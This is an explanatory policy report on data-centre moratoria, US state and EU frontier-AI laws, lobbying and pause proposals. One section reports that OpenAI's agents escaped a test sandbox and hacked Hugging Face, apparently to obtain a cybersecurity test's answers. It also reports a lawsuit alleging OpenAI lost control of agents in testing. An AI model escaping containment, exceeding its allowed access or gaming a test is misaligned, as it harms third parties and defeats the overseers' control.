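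State regulators approved the power contracts that December, despite further protests. Fortune reports that construction of the $16 billion project began only weeks after the local vote against it. The residents had persuaded the board, but it could not sustain its refusal.

### A refused pipeline route in New Mexico

Opponents have done more to delay another Oracle and OpenAI campus, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The county commission approved it 4–1 in September 2025, over objections about water and pollution. But the campus was going to run on its own gas-fired power plants, which needed state permits and a new pipeline. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced what happened next through public filings.

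The developers applied for two separate plants, each designed to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules begin. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving more than 7,000 public comments, the officials ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months.

That month the State Land Office also refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Oracle withdrew its applications for gas turbines in April and proposed fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas. Federal regulators then began a full review of the pipeline, and the pipeline company told them it had no other workable route.

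Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. In November, the research group Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still projected that the campus would be complete in 2028, with 1,750 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment.

State and federal decisions about air and land mattered more here than the county's approval. Opponents contributed to the delay by sending comments and intervening in the federal case, but the pipeline application lacked the required historic preservation clearance and would have had problems anyway.

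### Moratoria

By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Some local governments acted before anyone had proposed a data centre there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several such governments, along with 17 ballot measures on data centres that advanced during the year.

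| Place | Limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | One-year pause on new data centres that need more than 50 MW, from July 2026 | In force, with a stricter bill on its way to the governor |
| Texas | Halt to grid approvals until the state audits each project, from August 2026 | Environmental regulators are reviewing permits again |
| Maine | Statewide moratorium bill | Vetoed in April 2026 |
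| Woodford County, Kentucky | Permanent ban | Adopted in September 2026 |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Moratorium through 2031 | In force |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18-month moratorium from June 2026 | In force |
| Superior, Wisconsin | One-year moratorium from June 2026 | In force |
| United States | Calls for a national moratorium | No law |

New York's was the first statewide moratorium on data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul imposed it by executive order, so she can also end it without the legislature. It could affect a lot of construction, because more than 12,000 MW of large projects, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in the state (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Legislators want her to sign a stricter bill, and some rallied for it on 2 December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data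 Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

The Texas halt was much shorter for some permits. Governor Greg Abbott announced it on 3 August (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). It led to an audit of up to 300 projects, most of them data centres. By 18 November the state's environmental regulators had resumed their own reviews (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

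The measures that the US House energy committee was preparing to vote on in July did not include a data centre moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Leading and incoming House Democrats called for one on 17 November, after data centres had become a major issue in the midterm elections (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

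While a moratorium lasts, developers cannot get the permits they need, but most moratoria cover only one town or county and expire within two years. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the four Indiana counties with moratoria had no data centres, and that developers had planned less than 5 MW of capacity in all of Maine.

### Do developers simply build elsewhere?

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that local opposition has barely affected how much capacity companies will have by the end of 2026. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks individual sites using satellites and local filings. Over six months it changed its forecast for the data centres that the largest technology companies build for themselves by about 1 percent, and its forecast for rented ones by less than 5 percent.

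In their account, most of the projects that opponents stop are speculative, with no customer, equipment or agreed power supply. An experienced developer that meets resistance often withdraws before the vote so that opponents in other counties can't point to a refusal. It then redesigns the project or moves it to another site it has already acquired.

In Tucson, Arizona, a developer continued with a data centre project after the city formally refused to annex the site. The data centre was planned for Amazon, and residents objected to its use of water in a desert. Annexation would have given the project city water, but the city council voted unanimously against it in August 2025. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, kept the site, which is outside the city limits, and switched to air cooling, which uses far less water. State regulators approved its power contract in December.

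Developers have dropped other projects without announcing a replacement. In North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250 MW campus in Wake County after protests and a change in zoning rules, according to Rogelberg (2026). Its customers may have found space elsewhere, which a count of cancellations would not show.

SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors, and its article attacks competing estimates. Among them is the data firm Sightline Climate's estimate that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be late because of power and equipment shortages as well as opposition (Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026)). In the article, Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline treated many unrealistic announcements as firm plans. Their evidence for 2026 is better because they checked whether companies were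 building.

But their forecast is less informative about later years. They published it in June, before New York and Texas acted, and most data centres due to open in 2026 had their permits by then. Getting from buying land to opening a data centre can take more than four years, so refusals in 2026 may mostly affect capacity planned for 2028 or later.

Moving also takes time. Helen Kou of BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, told Latitude Media that delays were cancelling out the time developers had saved by finding faster ways to get power. There is little spare capacity to use in the meantime. Only 1.4 percent of rentable capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, and local approvals had become a constraint, alongside power and fibre connections (Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*).

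A data centre developer can usually choose among many counties, whereas Harvard could not easily move its laboratory out of Cambridge. Each new moratorium reduces that choice. If enough places with good power supplies refused data centres, developers would have to accept slower or more expensive sites, or build abroad, where Gulf states are offering energy and capital. So far, too few projects have been cancelled to have that effect.

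### What a year's delay does to computing power

Suppose a developer plans to multiply its computing power by *g* over the next year, and a share *s* of the new capacity arrives a year late. At the end of the year its computing power falls short of the plan by

*s* × (*g* − 1)/*g*.

For example, a developer with 100 units of computing power might plan to have 200 by the end of the year. If 20 of the new units are late, it will have 180, which is 10 percent less than planned.

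Doubling is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI projects that the computing power of the largest single site will grow about 3.4-fold between July 2026 and January 2028, or a little more than twofold a year. If growth is steady, the shortfall can also be expressed as time:

| Share of the year's new capacity that is late | Shortfall at the end of the year | How far behind plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | About 2 weeks |
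| 20% | 10% | About 8 weeks |
| 50% | 25% | About 5 months |

The first row is close to SemiAnalysis's largest revision for 2026, and the last uses Sightline's highest figure for delays from all causes. After a one-time delay, the developer catches up when the late sites open, but it stays behind by the same percentage if the same share is late every year.

The calculation assumes that the developer can't rent replacement capacity and that every megawatt provides the same computing power. Newer chips do more with each megawatt, so losing new sites would remove more computing power than the calculation suggests. A developer can also protect its research by giving model training priority over customers. Much also depends on a few giant sites, which an average doesn't show. The New Mexico campus alone accounts for 19 percent of the planned power of the five largest projects that Epoch AI tracks.

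### What opponents ask for

Anger about data centres has merged with a broader backlash against AI, as Bernard notes, and some opponents want to slow the technology down. But the most common objections are about utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The main data centre bill to pass the House of Representatives in 2026 would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the electricity they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026).

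A company can meet these demands without changing how it trains, tests or releases its models. It can pay for grid upgrades, use less water or build farther from houses. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, which it leases to the city for $10 a year.

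## Which laws now bind frontier AI developers, and who won them?

Rules on zoning, water and power affect AI developers only through their buildings, but a few laws apply to the models themselves. In early December 2026 the European Union (EU) and California each had one in force, and New York's was due to start on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. None limits how capable a model a company may train, although the EU can order a model off its market.

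### The bill that California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have gone further. It covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have had to test these models, have outsiders audit them every year, and remain able to shut them down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

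Campaign groups including Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. In August 2024 Wiener removed two provisions from the bill, one creating a state agency and the other letting the attorney general sue over careless safety practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes like these, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

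Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed the bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered the most expensive models even when their uses were harmless, but not smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

### What survived in SB 53

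Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative, and Wiener used their recommendations to write SB 53. Encode sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its main requirements took effect on 1 January 2026.

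A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage (MultiState, 2025). Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state assessments of the risks from models it uses only internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

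The law does not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut them down. A mid-2025 draft still included annual outside audits, according to the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but these were removed before the final vote. Late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

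SB 53's supporters have a case for starting with disclosure. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave people unprotected, and that SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws. The state can also fine a company that ignores its own plan.

SB 53 also closed a possible route for campaigners through local government. According to the California Legislature's summary, it overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot regulate how Anthropic manages that risk the way Cambridge regulated Harvard's laboratory.

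### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

Over two and a half days in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they escaped. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deceptive behaviour counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mission Local adds that the reporting rules cover incidents outside an evaluation, and the hack began during one. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it had given limited access.

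Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November under older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His complaint alleges that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

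Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which could put tighter limits on how it tests models than SB 53 does. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. California courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, so 400 customers would be enough to match SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. State lawyers similarly used general laws against the tobacco companies when legislatures had not acted.

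SB 53 itself has little record of enforcement. In February and again in September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The second time, it said OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In December Bonta said his office was monitoring compliance, but he has announced no penalty under the law.

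The hack changed OpenAI's position. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The next month Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory outside checks, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it, and much of the technology industry opposed it. The version the legislature passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

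Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with wording from California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and is setting up an office to oversee developers.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to Capitol Releases. Wiener had lost that requirement in California. But in all three states, the developer still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

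### The European rules

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute, pressed for some, and the European Parliament added them after the release of ChatGPT. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The final compromise kept binding rules but reserved the strictest for models that pose a "systemic risk".

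All providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the systemic-risk models must also test for dangers, reduce them, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

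Most leading developers signed a code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety, but both companies must still follow the law.

The Commission gained the power to fine these companies on 2 August 2026, so there are only four months of enforcement to judge. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, which is the closest any of these laws comes to limiting the technology. Such an order would not stop an American company from training the model or selling it elsewhere.

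In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission let the rules for general-purpose models start on time, but that November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which were due to start in August 2026. They would start as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Parliament and national governments agreed to the delay in 2026.

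### Do the computing thresholds still cover the leading models?

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

Anthropic can still be covered, because a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the computing power threshold. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it counts as a large frontier developer. A model's total includes the computing power used for its original training and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so improving an existing model can take it over the threshold.

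The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to a frontier developer's frontier models. Under the law, for example, a developer's incident reports must concern "one or more of its frontier models". A company could therefore be covered even if its newest and most capable model was not.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less. As training methods improve, the EU's threshold will cover models of a given ability for longer than California's, though not indefinitely. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same level of ability. A model that needed 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would need about 7 × 10^25 in 2026, below California's threshold but above the EU's. By 2028 it would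 need about 7 × 10^24 and fall below both.

California's technology department must review the definition of a frontier model every year from January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The department can only recommend a new threshold, so legislators would have to vote on any change.

### How binding are these laws?

| | EU model rules | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
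| Who can enforce it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Cost of a breach | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Coverage | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | Frontier developers, with most duties for those earning over $500 million | Nearly the same companies as in California |
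| How to undo it | Parliament and a large majority of governments amend the act | State repeal, a federal law or a court ruling | The same as in California |
| Change in conduct | Most leading developers signed the code of practice | More disclosure, though most leading developers already had frameworks | Not yet in force |

All three laws have an outside enforcer, and no company can repeal them, so they are more binding than anything protesters have won from AI companies directly. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation, or 0.005 percent of revenue. A company that cared only about money might accept California's fine to avoid even a day's delay to an important model, though it might care more about the bad publicity than the fine. A developer can also weaken the framework that SB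 53 makes it follow.

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to block states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. State officials of both parties and child-safety groups objected, and PauseAI asked its supporters to call their senators. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried to add federal pre-emption to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again.

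President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. California's laws are among the task force's targets, according to Moses. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and SB 53 was still in force a year later.

Congress could override state AI laws at any time. Food companies won a weak national labelling rule that displaced Vermont's stricter one, and a weak national AI law could displace California's in the same way. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

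Both sides have spent heavily to influence who writes such a law. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over state ones, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It named Alex Bores, a congressional candidate, as its first target. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

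Money on this scale could discourage legislators from proposing strict rules even if it changes few election results, because a candidate who has seen an opponent's budget may decide to work on other issues.

### Persuading legislators one at a time

Other campaigners have tried to build support among legislators without promoting a particular bill. ControlAI, which began in Britain, meets members of parliament, explains why it thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and asks them to sign a public statement. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. PauseAI got 60 parliamentarians to sign its letter about Google's broken promises.

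These signatures show that politicians from several parties will publicly support the cause, which few had done two years earlier. But signing a statement commits them to very little, and the campaigns have not yet produced a British law on frontier AI.

Encode and the Secure AI Project achieved more in California. They had a senator willing to carry a bill, a governor under pressure to offer something after vetoing SB 1047, and eventually the support of a large developer. They also accepted a law much weaker than the vetoed bill. Moses cites an estimate that only the equivalent of 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation in California.

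### Proposals to limit what companies may build

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would make existing systems illegal. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

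In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees made a milder request. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Earlier staff campaigns at Google and Microsoft had made demands of their employers. The letter's signatories may have turned to the government instead because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors.

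Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and giving the government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

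A 90-day delay would slow progress by about a third, and a 60-day delay by a quarter, if each generation of models took six months to build and all work on the next one stopped during the delay. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could continue with older models.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The suspicion has some basis, since large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and Philip Morris supported federal regulation that probably protected Marlboro. But the plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training, and the waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model. A law could exempt small developers, as SB 53 does from its main duties,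 and that would answer much of the objection.

The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws have also sent a joint letter asking the leading developers to reach an agreement among themselves, with outside verification. They said such an agreement would let companies act at once and would not replace legislation.

On 7 December 2026 Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill that shares some features with Amodei's plan. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers could use for recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models to train others, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). State officials would adjust both limits every three months, and independent evaluators would check monthly reports from the companies. Encode and the Secure AI Project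 are again sponsors.

If it passed, Becker's bill would be the first of these state laws to limit how companies develop AI. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so unless the bill gets the two-thirds vote needed to take effect sooner, its limits would probably not apply until 2028.

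## Which lessons from earlier campaigns carry over to frontier AI?

A cap on computing power for self-improvement would go much further than anything protesters have won from an AI company. Earlier campaigns help explain why a company would refuse such a limit and what a legislature would need to impose it. But AI developers resemble corporate egg buyers in some ways and cigarette makers in others, so which lessons apply depends on what campaigners ask for.

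### Six features compared

| | Eggs | Cigarettes | Modified crops | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession cost | Small, with a ceiling | Most of the profit | Small for supermarkets, large for seed companies | The whole plant | Small for disclosure, huge for stopping |
| Substitutes | Cage-free eggs | Few, for addicted smokers | Ordinary soy and maize | Coal, gas and imports | Rival chatbots, but nothing in place of a stronger model |
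| Number of firms | Thousands of buyers | Four large ones in the US | A few seed companies and big supermarkets | One owner or group per plant | A handful in the US, several in China |
| Exposure to consumers | High for restaurants | High, but smokers are addicted | High for supermarkets only | Low | High for chatbots, lower for business sales |
| Dependence on permits | Low | Low until 2009 | High | High | High for data centres, none for US training |
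| Rivalry between states | Low | Low | Trade disputes | Low | Intense |

Pressuring a company directly works better when the demand would cost it little, because even a modest campaign can hurt the company more than conceding would. When the demand threatens most of a company's profit, campaigners usually need legislation. AI developers face both kinds of demand.

The choice of target also depends on whether substitutes are available. ChatGPT users can switch to Claude in minutes, which helps a boycott over a particular decision such as a military contract. Limiting the technology itself is different. Supermarkets that dropped genetically modified soy could buy ordinary soy, and DuPont could replace CFCs with other refrigerants, but an AI developer that gives up its next model has only its present one to sell. There is therefore a stronger case for seeking such limits through legislation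 than through pressure on companies.

Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so a regulator has few companies to inspect. A joint promise is also easier to arrange among a few companies, as it was for Brazil's soy traders. But a developer that stayed out could take the others' customers, and a competition authority might treat the promise as a cartel. The small number of developers is therefore a reason to seek a law, or at least an agreement that the law clearly permits.

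Pressure on companies works better when they sell to consumers, so it is weaker against AI developers that sell mainly to businesses and governments. A permit requirement helps campaigns that target government, as it helped opponents of genetically modified crops in Europe. American developers need no approval for a model, so deadlock in Congress leaves them free to continue. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would reverse this by requiring federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, as Cappelletti reports.

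Rivalry between states weakens both company campaigns and national laws, since both can leave foreign competitors unaffected. It strengthens the case for a treaty, and the Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can work when it penalises countries that stay outside it. But the prospects for a treaty on AI are poor. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal in October, days after the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

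### Publishing test results and stopping training

Suppose an AI developer has $20 billion in yearly sales and keeps 50 cents of each dollar after the cost of running its models. Campaigners ask it to publish the results of its safety tests, which would cost it $50 million a year in extra staff and slightly later launches. If it refuses, it expects a boycott to reduce its sales by 2 percent, or $400 million, for a year. That would cost it $200 million in profit, so it publishes the results.

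Next, the campaigners ask the developer to stop training a stronger model while its competitors continue. Investors value the company at $1 trillion, mostly because of what they expect it to earn later. (This figure is cautious, since *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion and OpenAI one of about $1.4 trillion.) If falling behind would reduce that value by a tenth, stopping would cost the company $100 billion, or 500 times as much as the boycott. Even if every customer left for a year and then came back, the company would lose only $10 billion in profit. King found that share prices fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott, which for this company would be $5 billion.

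All of these numbers are invented except the valuations and King's average, but the gap is so wide that large errors would not change the result. The result for the first demand is less certain than it looks, because test results can lead to lawsuits or frighten customers. A developer with bad results could lose much more than $50 million by publishing them.

A law can close the gap only if its penalty is on the same scale as the profit. California's fines are far too small for that. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes the "corporate death penalty" for companies that break its ban. If that means losing the whole $1 trillion, the developer in the example would obey if it thought the chance of punishment was above 10 percent.

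### Would corporate campaigns work on AI developers?

In 2023 a researcher who had studied several social movements argued that AI campaigners should copy the animal advocates who won the cage-free pledges. AI already had expert institutes advising on policy and a few small protest groups, but the researcher thought it lacked organisations between the two, with permanent staff who would press particular companies and escalate when meetings failed. Anti-abortion activists seemed to have done better by boycotting everything a company sold than just one kind of product. Microsoft might therefore be easier to hurt over its chatbot than OpenAI, because campaigners could boycott Microsoft's many other products.

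The former Humane League campaigner replied that the costs might not be comparable, because there is no clear limit to what an AI developer could lose by falling behind. Even with over 90 percent of the search market, Google had gone into "code-red" mode because Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine.

In a later exchange, the campaigner accepted that if falling behind is so expensive, the threat of delaying a developer is also powerful. In the example above, losing a year's progress costs $100 billion, so losing a month costs roughly $8 billion, far more than the boycott. Campaigners who could credibly threaten a month's delay, perhaps through a staff walkout or a refused power connection, could win quite expensive safeguards. But they could not win a year's halt, because halting would cost the company more than the delay they threatened.

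OpenAI paused its own training after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a developer will sometimes stop alone, but OpenAI did so because an accident made continuing look dangerous to the company itself, and no campaign had asked for the pause.

The Humane League campaigner also worried that nobody could yet say exactly what an AI company should promise. Food companies gladly say they are "committed to animal welfare" but resist promises specific enough to check. Chicken campaigners did not know which breeds were healthiest, so they asked companies to commit to whatever breeds an independent certifier later approved. AI campaigners could likewise ask developers to use tests approved by an outside body. This demand is more practical than it was in 2023 because outside evaluators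 now work inside two of the companies, though the field still has no trusted certifier.

Companies may also adopt a safeguard to compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. By Amodei's account, those companies then became "much more interested" in the practices. This private pressure also offers companies a reward, and it probably works best when adopting a practice is less of a burden than losing good researchers.

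### What has changed since 2023

The researcher who compared AI protests with the European campaign against genetically modified crops was less hopeful about pressure on companies. Such campaigns might win safety policies, the researcher argued, but were unlikely to stop AI development because developers were not working for short-term profit, AI had too many uses for a boycott to cover, and many models were free. The researcher saw the protests' biggest weakness as the lack of support for a pause from any party in power.

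Some of these premises are now out of date. OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row. Paying customers therefore matter more now, as the boycott of ChatGPT showed. The conclusion about stopping development still holds, because the companies' valuations depend mostly on models they haven't built yet.

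An AI pause now has political allies. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). But many Democrats have not endorsed a pause, and President Trump has resisted stricter oversight. Opponents of genetically modified crops had allies in office and needed only a blocking minority of the EU's governments, whereas supporters of an AI pause need majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

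The researcher also thought AI companies were spending less on influence than the biotechnology industry had, which spent more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Campaigners have almost certainly lost that advantage. Leading the Future alone started with more than $100 million, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because it spends on elections rather than lobbying.

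In 2023 AI had not had a shock like mad cow disease. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and the Hugging Face hack followed in July. These events made it respectable within the industry to support a slowdown. They have not led to a federal law, just as the StarLink maize scare did not stop American approvals of genetically modified crops.

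New York and Illinois followed California in passing AI rules, and Illinois went further. The researcher was therefore also partly wrong to doubt that American states would compete to pass stricter rules, on the grounds that a company could move from California to Texas. But no state has passed a limit on training, which would give companies a stronger reason to move.

### The case against a mass movement

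If campaigns mainly lack political allies, a popular movement might produce them. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argued that trying to create one would do more harm than good. Useful AI policy changes with the technology, and a movement built around one demand struggles to adopt another. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is falling.

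Leicht also expected other causes to take over such a movement, because worries about jobs, the environment and big technology companies attract more people than arguments about loss of control. Legislators might dismiss real public concern if they learned that wealthy donors had organised part of it. Leicht thought the Senate's 99–1 vote against blocking state AI laws depended on opposition that looked spontaneous. Protesters could also discredit expert groups, particularly if both had the same funders. Leicht preferred narrow organisations that speak for a specific group, such as Encode, which began with young people.

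The record supports Leicht's preference for narrow groups, since Encode helped win SB 53 while the marchers won nothing from the companies. The computing thresholds in existing laws are becoming outdated much as Leicht predicted, and most opponents of data centres care more about water and electricity bills than about AI safety. But there is little sign so far that protest has discredited the experts. METR gained its unusual access to Anthropic after a year of hunger strikes and marches. Those protests were small, though, so they are a weak test of what a mass movement would do.

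Not every demand goes out of date. Opponents of genetically modified crops asked that none be sold without official approval, and officials could change the tests without campaigners having to change their demand. A demand that developers get a licence before training powerful models would have the same advantage.

Others think AI safety needs broad support to win major changes. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way to do so. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a coalition against the concentration of power, built in unions, churches and town halls. Such a coalition would be hard to hold together. Another Transformer article finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and superintelligence researchers. The European campaign against genetically modified crops united consumer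 groups, farmers and religious groups, but all of them wanted to keep out the same product.

### Why a company that will not stop alone may want a law

A developer that refuses to slow down alone may still benefit if everyone has to. Suppose stopping for a year would cost the company in the earlier example $100 billion if its competitors continued, but only $10 billion if they stopped too. Suppose it also values the lower risk of a disaster at $30 billion. It will refuse the protesters' demand to stop alone, but support a law that requires every developer to stop.

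Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by employees of AI companies, similarly says that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the letter's wording. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants a law that slows every American developer.

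A law that meets a campaign's demands can also cost the public money. According to Axios, about a third of American wealth is in shares whose value depends on AI. Legislators may hesitate to pass a law that would make those shares fall.

The usual objection is regulatory capture. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and slowing every company can protect whichever is ahead.

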